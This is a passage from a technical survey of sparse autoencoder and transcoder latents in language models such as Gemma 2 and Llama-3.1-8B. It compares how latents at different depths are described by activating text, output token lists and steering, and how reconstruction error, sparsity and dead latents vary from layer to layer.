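An output score predicts a latent's direct effect, but later layers could cancel it. To check, Liu and Deng took 100 latents with coherent output lists at each of eight layers in Gemma 2 9B and eight in Llama-3.1-8B. The test had three steps:

1. Run the text that activates the latent most strongly, stopping at the token where it peaks.
2. Set the latent's activation to zero and measure how much the logit of its top output token changes.
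3. Repeat this with a baseline latent that fails all three metrics, fires at the same position and has a decoder direction of almost the same length.

The latent with the coherent list had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. In Gemma, the median logit change was 1.4 at layer 5, 0.8 at layer 20 and 7.1 at layer 40. In Llama, it grew from 1.2 at layer 16 to 4.6 at layer 30. The baselines had medians between 0.02 and 0.13. A change of 0.8 alters a token's odds relative to a token with an unchanged logit by a factor of more than two.

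These large effects show that the output lists reflect more than the geometry of the weights. The comparison with the baseline is less convincing. A latent's contribution to the residual stream depends on both its activation and the length of its decoder direction, and Liu and Deng do not report matching activations. They tested each coherent latent where its activation peaked, but its partner only had to be active there, so the partner may often have added much less.

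Liu and Deng also report the size of the logit change without its sign. The common summary's claim about late layers requires that removing a latent make its top tokens less likely, and the size alone can't show that. In a tied model, removing an early detector for "salt" would change the logit of "salt" even if the model had no use for that effect. The test cannot check input lists because it removes what a latent writes, not what it reads.

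### Effects on the next layer's attention

Many latents without a coherent token list might instead help direct attention. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each position it can attend to, and attends most where the match is closest. Liu and Deng multiplied each decoder direction by the query and key matrices of the next layer. For latent i as the query and latent j as the key, a head with d dimensions gives the score

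s = (q_i · k_j) / √d

Each latent's scores were averaged over all keys, and these averages were summed within each layer. In both Gemma models, the total was negative in the early and late layers and strongly positive in the middle, the reverse of the U. In Llama, the total was negative in almost every layer, but its magnitude also peaked in the middle.

Liu and Deng give little weight to the difference in sign, because adding the same number to all of a query's scores doesn't change where the head attends. A query's average score over all keys is such a number, so the peak in the middle layers is weak evidence that latents there have more influence on attention.

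Their other measure avoids this problem. They called a latent a query specialist if, in at least one head, ten keys would receive more than 95% of its attention. On average across layers, 54% of latents in Gemma 2 9B and 10% in Llama qualified, and there were some at every depth. Removing a query specialist changed the head's attention far more than removing a baseline latent did. The median effect was largest at the shallowest layer tested (layer 5 of 42 in Gemma and layer 10 of 32 in Llama), so it doesn't seem to peak in the middle.

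In the Gemma models, but not in Llama, the number of specialists also rose and fell in a two-layer cycle. Gemma 2's attention has a cycle of the same length, alternating between nearby tokens and the whole text. Neighbouring Gemma layers can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to a gradual move from tokens to concepts.

In Gemma, latents with coherent token lists generally had lower attention scores than other latents. The same was true of Llama's output predictors, but its early token readers could have higher scores than other latents. This makes sense if the next attention block depends on exactly which tokens are present, as it does when it joins "po" and "or" into "poor".

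### Latents that make tokens less likely

An output list normally shows the tokens that a latent promotes, but a latent can also lower tokens' logits, and some researchers inspect both effects. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, includes the most suppressed tokens in the displays used to label transcoder latents.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found a way to identify units that mainly promote or mainly suppress tokens. They computed each neuron's output scores for the whole vocabulary and described their distribution with two statistics, where m is the mean score and d the standard deviation:

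skew = average of ((score − m) / d)³

kurtosis = average of ((score − m) / d)⁴

Suppose a neuron raises the scores of two tokens out of 100 by 5 and leaves the rest at zero. The skew is about 6.9 and the kurtosis about 48, compared with 0 and 3 for a normal distribution. If the neuron lowers the two scores by 5, the kurtosis stays the same but the skew becomes −6.9. High kurtosis therefore indicates a strong effect on a few tokens, and the sign of the skew separates prediction neurons from suppression neurons. Partition neurons, which raise the scores of one large part of the vocabulary and lower those of the other, have a high standard deviation instead.

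Gurnee and colleagues applied this to five 24-layer GPT-2 medium models trained from different random starting points. Prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the model onwards, with a sudden shift towards suppression neurons at the very end. Because GPT-2 has tied embeddings, they repeated the analysis on five untied Pythia models and found largely the same pattern.

One suppression neuron lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. Surprisingly, suppression neurons fire much more often when the next token belongs to the group they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons fire when such a token is plausible but uncertain, and that the model combines them with prediction neurons to produce better-calibrated probabilities.

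Studies of whole blocks also find late suppression, though it isn't always helpful. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-3B counts the characters in a word, its last two layers lower the probability of the correct answer. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) describes a more useful case, in which a model listing several answers suppresses those it has already given.

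In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B handle negation mainly by promoting alternatives, though they also partly suppress the excluded concept. Given a prompt such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", the models built a representation of "not an amphibian" in their middle layers, which promoted alternatives such as "mammal". Zhou and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to find latents in the MLP output that strengthened this representation.

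Much less is known about suppression in dictionaries. At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Bloom and Lin found that most latents have a roughly normal distribution of output scores, with some outliers. A latent's most promoted tokens often form a recognisable group, but its most suppressed tokens usually don't. One exception is a latent that promotes "Mr" and men's names, and whose ten most suppressed tokens mostly relate to women. Its scores have no negative skew, so a search based on skew would miss it.

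Bloom and Lin found latents with negative skew, which they call suppression features. Unlike Gurnee and colleagues' suppression neurons, these have low kurtosis, and Bloom and Lin see no clear boundary between them and latents that split the vocabulary by initial spaces or capital letters. They plotted skew and kurtosis for every layer but didn't count the latents of each kind.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) report latents at the last layer of Gemma 2 2B that each promote or suppress tokens with the same first letter. They also found that dense latents, which fire very often, tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so a dictionary needs two latents to represent positive and negative values along one direction. In such a pair, one latent promotes the tokens that the other suppresses.

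Late suppression neurons may well have counterparts in transcoders, since *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder latents are essentially single neurons. Counterparts are less certain in residual-stream dictionaries, because these reconstruct the sum of all the blocks' outputs.

No published study seems to have counted, layer by layer, the latents that suppress tokens. Liu and Deng's metrics use only the highest-scoring tokens, so a latent that suppresses opening parentheses but promotes no specific tokens would fail their test. If such latents are common in the last layers, the test underestimates how many latents there act directly on the output. Applying the same metrics to the ten lowest-scoring tokens at every layer would show how many of these latents the test misses.

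## Describing features by their inputs or by their effects

An output list predicts a latent's effect from its weights, without running the later layers. Researchers can also measure the effect by steering, which means amplifying the latent while the model runs and examining the text it generates. The common summary describes early latents by what activates them and late latents by what they make the model produce. If researchers described every latent both ways, early and late layers might look less different.

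### One latent, three descriptions

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a latent that fires on the word "primary". It comes from a residual-stream dictionary at layer 8, in the first half of both models they studied, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Its output list starts with other spellings of the word, such as "PRIMARY" and "Primary", so its activating text and its weights seem to match.

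Steering suggests a different description of the latent. Arad and colleagues amplified it while the model continued the phrase "She saw a". Weak amplification had no visible effect, but strong amplification made the model repeat "school", with an occasional "primary". Later layers apparently respond to the latent as if the current word were "primary" and predict what usually comes next.

With moderate amplification, the model wrote about "a teacher who was responsible for teaching her son", which Arad and colleagues count as no effect. A teacher would fit with a primary school, but a single sentence could easily be a coincidence.

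By contrast, the output list of a latent at layer 22 contains forms of "hair", none of which are among the tokens that activate it most strongly. With the latent set to a suitable strength, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. The output list describes this latent's effect well but would be a poor guide to the text that activates it.

### Descriptions from text, weights and measured effects

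Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared descriptions from three sources. A language model wrote each description from one kind of evidence:

- Activating text: passages in which the latent fires strongly.
- Vocabulary projection: the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens in the latent's output list.
- Token changes: the tokens whose logits rise or fall most, on average, when the latent is amplified in 32 random passages.

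They then tested whether each description predicted the latent's activation and effect. For activation, a second model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the latent more strongly on average.

To test whether a description matched a latent's effect, they steered the model separately with that latent and with two random latents. A judge then chose which of the three sets of text fit the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time. They adjusted the steering so that every latent changed the next-token probabilities by about the same amount.

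The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed, averaged over layers.

| Model and site | Test | Activating text | Vocabulary projection | Token changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MLP output | Activation | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MLP output | Effect | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | Activation | 44.4 | 23.7 | 25.4 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | Effect | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 |
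| GPT-2 small, MLP output | Activation | 39.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP output | Effect | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that activating text better predicts when a feature activates, while vocabulary projection and token changes better predict its effect. The table clearly supports the claim about activation. Support for the claim about effects is clearer in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, where the effect scores were 49.2% for activating text, 56.5% for vocabulary projection and 54.9% for token changes. In GPT-2 small's residual stream, the three sources predicted the effect about equally well.

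Descriptions that used both kinds of evidence usually did best. Adding the vocabulary projection to the activating text raised the activation score for GPT-2 small's residual stream from 44.4% to 59.6%, so a latent's effects can even help explain when it fires.

Vocabulary projection predicted a feature's effect gradually better in later layers. Effect scores were substantially lower for MLP latents than for residual-stream latents. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this may be because each MLP block changes the residual stream only gradually. But they had matched the size of the effect on the next token, so weaker effects in this test can't by themselves explain the lower scores.

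Gur-Arieh and colleagues also manually compared the input and output descriptions of 100 Gemma 2 latents whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the latents. For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together. For example, one latent fires on text about business competition and promotes the idea of war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". For another 23%, the output description was a broader version of the input description, and for the remaining 13% the two had no clear relation.

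### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues gave each latent two numbers, both based on the top 20 tokens in its output list. For the input score, they took up to 100 sentences that activate the latent and collected the most strongly activating token from each:

input score = activating tokens that are also in the output list / all activating tokens collected

For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplified the latent strongly. They then found the token from the output list that the model ranked highest. If that token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, then

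P = (1 − r / V) × p

output score = P with amplification − P without it

The rank makes almost no difference to the output score. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rank no lower than 100th, and Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so the factor in brackets would be at least 0.9996. The output score is therefore roughly the probability of the best token on the list after amplification. It is 0.81 for the "hair" latent, which has an input score of 0, and 0.000005 for the "primary" latent, which has an input score of 0.82.

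Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores were near zero. In the last third, input scores fell to near zero and output scores rose. Between these regions, both scores were low. Few latents scored high on both.

The input score doesn't measure how much a latent depends on the input, so this result supports the early and late parts of the common summary less strongly than it seems to. A latent that fires only on "trade" and promotes only "war" would have an input score of zero. The fall in input scores therefore shows that a latent's activating and promoted tokens become less alike with depth, but not that late latents lack clear triggers. Liu and colleagues' tests of activating text suggest that late latents often have clear triggers.

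Gemma 2's tied embeddings probably also raise the input scores of early latents, whose output lists tend to repeat the tokens that activate them. Arad and colleagues tested only Gemma 2, so their results cannot show whether this pattern would appear in a model with untied embeddings.

The exceptions also reveal a problem with the output score, which can miss a strong effect if the effect involves tokens outside the latent's top 20. A latent at layer 18 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B has "contact" at the top of its output list and scores 0.87 for input and 0.22 for output. Amplifying it made the model write "lenses". Amplifying a layer 3 latent for "have" and "has" made it write "been". Both resemble the "primary" latent, which made the model write "school". They have higher output scores probably because "lenses" and "been" happened to be in their top 20 tokens, while "school" was apparently missing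 from the list for "primary".

### Choosing latents to steer with

Arad and colleagues developed the output score to find latents that steer well. They measured success by counting how many tokens from a latent's output list appeared in each 20-token continuation. The average was between 0.5 and 0.6 for all latents, and between 1.1 and 1.4 for those with output scores above 0.9.

Depth explains only part of this gain. Among later-layer latents alone, the average was about 0.8, and selecting by output score still raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4. Many late latents are therefore poor at promoting the tokens on their own output lists. However, the output score and the measure of success use the same list, so some agreement is inevitable.

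AxBench, a public benchmark for steering, avoids this circularity. A language model judges whether the steered text includes the intended concept, is fluent and follows the instructions, giving an overall score from 0 to 2. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, selecting latents with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of 42, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

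Arad and colleagues describe the overall gain as two- to threefold, but this compares their results with AxBench's published scores of 0.191 and 0.140. The gain over their own unfiltered results is about 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31.

Liu and colleagues found no such gain at layer 20 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. Their judge, instructions and rule for setting the steering strength were different, so the two results may not conflict. The benefit of the output score may depend on the model or the test.

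Even in the last layer, the top tokens don't fully describe what a latent does. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on the last layer of two reasoning models. They looked for latents that promote words typical of a reasoning strategy, such as backtracking, and chose the one that steered best in a small trial. On competition mathematics problems, a judge found more of the intended strategy in 76% of cases on average when they steered with the latent, compared with 41% when they directly raised the logits of the typical words. A latent in the last layer changes the scores of the whole vocabulary, and some of its effect probably comes from tokens too far down the list for anyone to inspect.

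The difference between detecting a concept and changing the output also appears outside sparse dictionaries. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, built single directions for chosen concepts in ten language models. Directions based on activation values were best at detecting the concepts, while changing the output worked best with directions based on gradients, which measure how a small change would affect the model's loss.

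The text that activates a feature can even suggest the wrong direction for that feature's effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares an activation-based score with the effects of very slight steering and reports that the two had opposite signs in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the setting.

### Measured effects from the first layer to the last

Liu and colleagues rejected vocabulary projection as the standard for judging output descriptions because its reliability changes with depth. In early layers, the output list often just repeats the activating tokens. In late layers, it comes closer to the effect of steering. In middle layers, neither the output list nor the activating text reliably shows what the latent does.

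They instead amplified each latent in text that already activates it, usually at the token where it fires most strongly. They recorded the 30 tokens whose logits rose most and the 30 whose logits fell most. Their output score, which is unrelated to Arad and colleagues' score of the same name, measures how well a description fits these changes:

output score = (rises that the description covers − falls that it covers) / all rises

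For example, suppose that amplifying a latent raises the logits of "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "the" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 1. The description "affectionate words" covers "cute" and "lovely", so it scores 5/6, or 0.83. "Adjectives" also covers "fierce", so it scores (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

Liu and colleagues compared two kinds of description for 20 latents at each of five layers in Gemma 2 2B. One kind came from Gur-Arieh and colleagues' token changes, and the other from Liu and colleagues' agent, which could revise its description and collect more evidence.

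| Layer (0 to 25) | Token changes | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.108 | 0.637 |
| 6 | 0.270 | 0.651 |
| 12 | 0.194 | 0.617 |
| 18 | 0.355 | 0.696 |
| 24 | 0.461 | 0.733 |

The score was more than four times as high at layer 24 as at layer 0 with token changes, but the difference was small with the agent. Many early latents therefore seem to have effects that a careful description can capture, even though a first attempt often fails.

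The agent's scores may make the early layers look better than they are. The agent could revise each description for up to ten rounds using feedback from the same kind of score, so some descriptions may fit the recorded tokens without capturing a more general effect. The score is also divided by the total rise in logits, so a latent that barely changes the output can score as well as one that changes it a lot.

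A latent may also have an effect that can be described but has no clear use. One latent at layer 0 fires on forms of "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". Liu and colleagues found no support for a connection between this input and the words it promotes. Another layer 0 latent is easier to understand. It fires on filenames and promotes words such as "open", "sort" and "docx".

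### Distance from the output

Describing features by their inputs rather than their effects can change how a layer appears in a survey. Descriptions based only on activating text can miss output roles, such as those of the 114 first-letter latents that Sun and colleagues found in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. The passages that activate such a latent may have little else in common.

Output lists alone have the opposite problem. They can make early latents look meaningless, as in Llama-3.1-8B, or make them seem to predict the word the model has just processed, as in Gemma 2.

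Steering avoids some of these problems, but its effects are also harder to interpret in early layers. Paulo and colleagues amplified latents in Gemma 2 9B and had a language model describe the resulting changes in next-token probabilities. They then tested whether steered text made the description more likely than ordinary text did:

intervention score = average of [log p(description given steered text) − log p(description given ordinary text)]

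Scores were low in early layers and higher in later ones. Paulo and colleagues think this is probably because later layers are closer to the output. But being close to the output isn't enough to make a latent's effects interpretable, since latents from a randomly initialised dictionary had uninterpretable effects even in late layers.

Latents were compared at strengths that changed the next-token probabilities by the same amount, so weak steering alone doesn't explain the early latents' low scores. An early latent's effect may depend more on context than a later latent's does. A latent for "primary" could promote "school" in one passage, "care" in another and "election" in a third, as later layers combine it with the surrounding words. No short description of the promoted tokens would then fit every passage, although the latent would help the model's predictions in all of them.

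There is some evidence that latents with low scores still affect a model's predictions. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes an experiment on a residual-stream dictionary at layer 15 of a Gemma 2 model. The researchers set each latent to zero at the token where it fired most strongly and looked for changes in the predictions that followed. For 14,565 of the 16,384 latents (89%), this had a substantial effect on at least one generated token. The test is lenient, and it doesn't show that the effects are easy to describe, but it suggests that low scores in the middle layers don't mean the latents there do nothing.

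Latents can also need different amounts of amplification for reasons unrelated to their roles. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that latents whose decoder directions have many close neighbours need less amplification, because steering one latent also strengthens its neighbours. Arad and colleagues used the same steering factor at every layer, so if latents in early dictionaries have fewer close neighbours, they could look weaker for that reason alone.

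Weak steering in early layers is therefore not good evidence that early latents lack output roles. Their distance from the output is a plausible reason for the weak steering, and the "primary" latent shows how this could happen. But some latents may have no role at all, because dictionary training rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not the model uses what they represent.

A more direct test would be to amplify each latent twice at the same strength, first letting the later layers respond normally and then holding the outputs of all later blocks at their original values. The second run would leave only the latent's direct effect on the logits. If distance explains the weak results, early latents should have a small or misleading direct effect, and most of their useful effect should appear only when the later layers can respond.

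## Reconstruction error and sparsity by depth

No dictionary reconstructs its layer exactly, and activating text, output lists and steering can't describe the missing part because they describe only the dictionary's latents. If more is missing at greater depth, comparisons between early and late latents leave out more of the late layers. The error may also reflect differences between the layers themselves, since a vector made of a few common features should be easier to reconstruct than one made of many rare ones.

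### Three measures of fidelity

Let m be the mean activation at a layer. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the dictionary's error with the error of always guessing m:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − m‖²

Explained variance is normally 1 − FVU. Both Gemma suites use this definition. For Llama Scope, He and colleagues instead divided the error by the activation's squared length:

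explained variance in Llama Scope = 1 − ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖²

These formulas can give very different results for the same dictionary. Suppose activations have an average squared length of 100, of which 90 comes from the mean and 10 from variation around it, and the average squared error is 4. Llama Scope's formula gives 1 − 4/100, or 96%, while the usual formula gives 1 − 4/10, or 60%. A dictionary with no active latents, but with a decoder bias equal to the mean, would score 90% on Llama Scope's formula and 0% on the usual one.

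Percentages from Llama Scope and Gemma Scope are therefore not comparable. Comparing layers within Llama Scope is also risky. If the mean's share of the squared length varies across layers, the explained variance will change with depth even if the FVU stays the same.

The third measure is delta loss. Researchers replace x with x̂, let the remaining layers run, and calculate

delta loss = prediction loss with x̂ − prediction loss with x

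Lieberum and colleagues use this as their main measure because FVU doesn't reflect whether the model uses what the dictionary misses.

### Error from the first layer to the last

Reconstruction error falls as more latents are active, so a fair comparison of layers needs a similar L0 at each. Gemma Scope has dictionaries at several sparsity levels for each layer, which give a curve of error against L0. Llama Scope (He et al.) set L0 to about 50 at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma Scope 2 (McDougall et al.) used a penalty that grows with the squared distance between L0 and a target. That target was 10 or 100 in the dictionaries that cover every layer.

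Lieberum and colleagues report that performance is consistent across Gemma 2 2B and 9B and changes smoothly with depth at all three sites. These results show no sign of an abrupt boundary between stages, although the kinds of feature could change abruptly even if the error does not.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) report the unexplained variance of residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. At each of the 26 layers, they chose the 16,000-latent dictionary with L0 closest to 100. Unexplained variance was lowest at layer 0 (0.06) and highest at layer 22 (0.53), three layers before the last.

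These figures come from prompts for six tasks, such as two-digit addition and multiple-choice science questions. Prompts that share a template may vary less around their mean than ordinary text does, which would raise the FVU even if the absolute error were the same, so 0.53 may be too high for general text. On these prompts, though, the latents at layer 22 account for less than half of the variance. Liu and colleagues described latents at layers 18 and 24 from dictionaries of the same width for the same model, so even good descriptions of those latents may leave out much of what the layers contain.

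Only some other kinds of model show similar curves. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found that deeper layers of diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several passes, usually needed a larger L0 to reach the same explained variance. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) used a fixed L0 and reports that explained variance in an 18-layer model of gene activity peaked at about 85% at layers 3 and 4 and fell to 77% at the last layer. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) also used a fixed L0, but found that explained variance was lowest at layer 6 and then partly recovered.

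### Sparsity at similar fidelity

Researchers can also keep the error low at every layer and compare how many features each layer needs. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) did this in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* for four small BERT models with two to eight layers. They used sparse coding, which finds the directions and activations by repeated optimisation, without an encoder. They set the penalties so that the reconstruction explained at least 98% of the variance at every layer.

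A plain count of active features proved unreliable in their tests, so they preferred measures that give weak features less weight. One of these is roughly

weighted count = sum of activations / largest activation

For activations of 5, 2 and 1, this gives 8/5, or 1.6, instead of 3. The main measure adds a penalty for the remaining error. Both measures were close to the true number of features, up to about 20, on synthetic data where that number was known.

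The BERT activations were sparsest at the embedding layer, became less sparse with depth, and then became sparser again in the last layers. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model detects more high-level features as depth increases, and finally keeps only the ones it needs to predict the next token. The late increase in sparsity may be real, but their explanation needs at least some adjustment because BERT is trained to fill in masked words, not to predict the next token.

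The rise from the first layer agrees with the results for Gemma 2 2B. The fall at the end is harder to compare because the models, texts and measures all differ. Li and Subramani found the highest error at layer 22 of 26, by which point one might expect the narrowing to have begun, but the figures for Gemma do not rule out a drop in the last three layers.

### Longer vectors and dominant directions

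A uniform increase in activation length with depth can't explain the rise in FVU. If every vector at a layer doubles in length and the reconstruction doubles with it, the squared error and the variance both quadruple, so the FVU stays the same. Lieberum and colleagues say that activation lengths can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites, but the Gemma and Llama suites rescale each layer's activations to a standard size before training.

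Uneven growth can change the FVU considerably. If a few vectors become enormous, most of the variance may lie along one direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a single direction holds 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models it covers. Dictionaries rebuild this direction almost perfectly. If w is its share of the variance, then

FVU ≈ (1 − w) × FVU outside the dominant direction

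In Qwen-2.5-7B, the study's dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

The study also gives the dominant direction's share of the variance at several depths of Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers. The last column of the table shows what the FVU would be if a dictionary missed 20% of the remaining variance at every depth.

| Depth in Pythia-160M | Share of the dominant direction | FVU if the dictionary misses 20% of the rest |
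|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 10% | 18% |
| Layers 3 to 5 | about 93% | 1.4% |
| Layer 10 | 45% | 11% |
| After the final normalisation | 6% | 19% |

If one direction dominated the activations in the middle layers, those layers would look by far the easiest to reconstruct, and the error would seem to rise sharply towards the output, even with equally good dictionaries at every layer. Some of the late rise in Gemma 2 2B could come from this effect. The low error at layer 0 probably has another cause, since no direction dominates that layer in Pythia-160M.

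The dominant direction's effect depends on the model and on which tokens researchers exclude. In Llama-3.1-8B, excluding the first position lowers the direction's share from 97% to 3%. Llama Scope excludes the start token, so its effect should be small. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share is still 99.7% after the same exclusion. For Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the dominant direction is about 2.1 times the total FVU.

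Removing the dominant direction before training, then adding it back to the reconstruction, tests whether that direction also makes the dictionary worse. This lowered the error in all other directions by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models tested. In most of the models, the dominant direction distorts the score much more than it harms the dictionary.

### More features per token

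Suppose that each activation is a sum of equally strong, perpendicular features, and that a perfect dictionary can use at most 100 latents per token. If an early layer has 60 features per token, the error is zero. If a later layer has 200, the dictionary fails to reconstruct half of the activation's squared length. If it could use 200 latents per token (an L0 of 200), the error at the later layer would also be zero.

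A fixed L0 can therefore turn a difference in the number of features needed into a difference in error, but it doesn't create the underlying difference. *DLM-Scope* varied L0, and Deng and colleagues kept fidelity high at every layer. Both still found that the number of features needed for a good reconstruction changed with depth.

Reconstruction error also varies with position in the text within a single layer. Lieberum and colleagues measured this using dictionaries with 131,000 latents for the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. The error was close to zero at the start and rose rapidly over the first few tokens. In the residual stream, it kept rising and gradually levelled off. For MLP outputs, it peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly. The patterns were similar in other layers.

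Depth is constant in this comparison, so something about the preceding text must make later tokens harder to reconstruct. The natural explanation is that attention brings in more information when more text is available, so each vector needs more features. The same process could make deeper layers harder to reconstruct, because their vectors have passed through more attention blocks.

### Curved data

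More features may not be the whole explanation, because some information may not fit into separate linear directions. Points on a circle differ only in their position around it, but no straight line passes near all of them. A dictionary can cover the circle with many latents, each representing a short arc, and more latents allow shorter arcs.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, tested whether such shapes explain why some layers are harder than others. They used 844 residual-stream dictionaries from Gemma Scope, covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they fitted a curve of the form

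error ≈ A × n^(−α)

where n is the number of latents, and A and α depend on L0. A larger α means that extra latents help more. If α is 0.1, four times as many latents reduce the error by 13%. If it is 0.3, they reduce it by 34%.

Zaher and colleagues then compared α with measures of the activations' shape, including intrinsic dimension (the number of independent ways a vector can vary locally) and curvature (how far the activations depart from a flat surface). In both models, these measures predicted α for layers left out of the fit, which depth alone could not do reliably. A layer's depth is therefore not enough to reliably predict how much a larger dictionary will help there.

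Intrinsic dimension and curvature both change with depth, so their effects are hard to separate in real models. Zaher and colleagues therefore trained dictionaries on 150 synthetic datasets in which the two varied independently. Intrinsic dimension determined how quickly reconstruction error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature determined how much error remained at the largest dictionary size. So a layer could be hard to reconstruct because its activations are curved, even if their intrinsic dimension is no higher than in an easier layer.

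Most Gemma layers have only two dictionary sizes in common, so α for those layers is basically the slope between two points, and the fit cannot show where the error would level off. Zaher and colleagues also divided the error by squared length, as He and colleagues did. This should affect α less than the size of the error, because the denominator doesn't depend on the number of latents.

Li and Subramani cite earlier work that found the highest intrinsic dimension in the middle layers. The error they measured peaked much later, at layer 22 of 26, so intrinsic dimension alone probably doesn't explain that peak.

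### Errors with fewer layers left to act through

The number of layers that follow can affect delta loss but not FVU, which compares vectors at the layer itself. Later layers may reduce or amplify the effect of an error, while an error in the last layer goes straight into the final normalisation and the output matrix.

In *DLM-Scope*, dictionaries with too few active latents tended to disturb the model's predictions more in deeper layers. But those layers also had larger reconstruction errors at the same L0, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the error's size from the effect of its distance to the output. At some layers, inserting a dictionary lowered the loss, so a small delta loss doesn't guarantee a faithful reconstruction.

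Comparisons between activation sites show more clearly that similar reconstruction errors can raise the model's loss by different amounts. In both Gemma suites, FVU was similar at all sites, but delta loss was higher for the residual stream than for MLP or attention outputs. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that this is because each block adds so little to the residual stream that even a large error in its output has little effect on the rest of the model.

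Llama Scope (He et al.), by contrast, found that residual-stream dictionaries generally did better than those at other sites, including on delta loss. Dividing by squared length might inflate the residual stream's explained variance, but it doesn't affect delta loss, so this disagreement needs another explanation.

The effect of a reconstruction error on the loss depends on the error's direction as well as its size. Zaher and colleagues cite work in which a dictionary's error raised the loss several times as much as a random error of the same size, and the ratio varied between layers. Adding random errors of the same relative size at every layer would help isolate the effect of depth, since the quality of the dictionary would no longer matter.

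### The exception at Llama's last layer

He et al. also tested whether dictionaries trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B work on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions. They applied all 64 residual-stream dictionaries, two for each layer, to about 4,000 chat histories. They saw no significant worsening in delta loss or L0 except with the two dictionaries for layer 31, the last layer, and did not investigate why those two did worse.

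Instruction training changes which tokens the model should produce, so it might change the last layer's activations more than those of earlier layers. That would support the view that late layers are specialised for output. But the activations might have changed just as much at other layers, and later blocks might have compensated for the reconstruction errors there. L0 could help distinguish these explanations because, like FVU, it doesn't depend on later layers. A jump in L0 only at layer 31 would suggest that the activations had changed more there.

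The comparison also used different text for each model. At layer 15, replacing the activations with the larger dictionary's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.162 in the base model but only 0.090 in the Instruct model. He et al. caution that the smaller increase may not mean the dictionary fits the Instruct model better, since chat tasks may be less sensitive to errors. Running the base model on the same chats would show how much of the difference at each layer comes from the text.

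Lieberum and colleagues did a similar test on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, for which they had also trained dictionaries at layers 9, 20 and 31 of 42. The base model's dictionaries raised the loss only slightly more than those trained on the instruction-tuned model, although the gap in FVU was wider. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that instruction training adds some chat features that have little effect on the next token. Layer 31 is only three quarters of the way through the model, so the test could not have detected an exception at the last layer. Gemma Scope 2 includes dictionaries for the instruction-tuned models at every layer, so researchers can now repeat the comparison at the last layer of five more models.

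## Features that never fire and features that fire constantly

In a dictionary of 32,768 latents with an L0 of 50, the average latent fires on about 0.15% of tokens, but some never fire and others fire on half of all tokens. Researchers can count both kinds at every layer without describing any latent, which avoids the problems with labels and prompts. But the counts depend heavily on how the dictionary is initialised and on what its training penalises.

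### Latents that are dead before training

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) compares dictionaries trained with the same settings on models of language, images, proteins and DNA. Almost no latents were dead in the dictionary for GPT-2, compared with 72% in the one for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure. In ESM3, a protein model with 48 layers, the share of dead latents fell from more than 80% in early layers to less than 20% in later ones.

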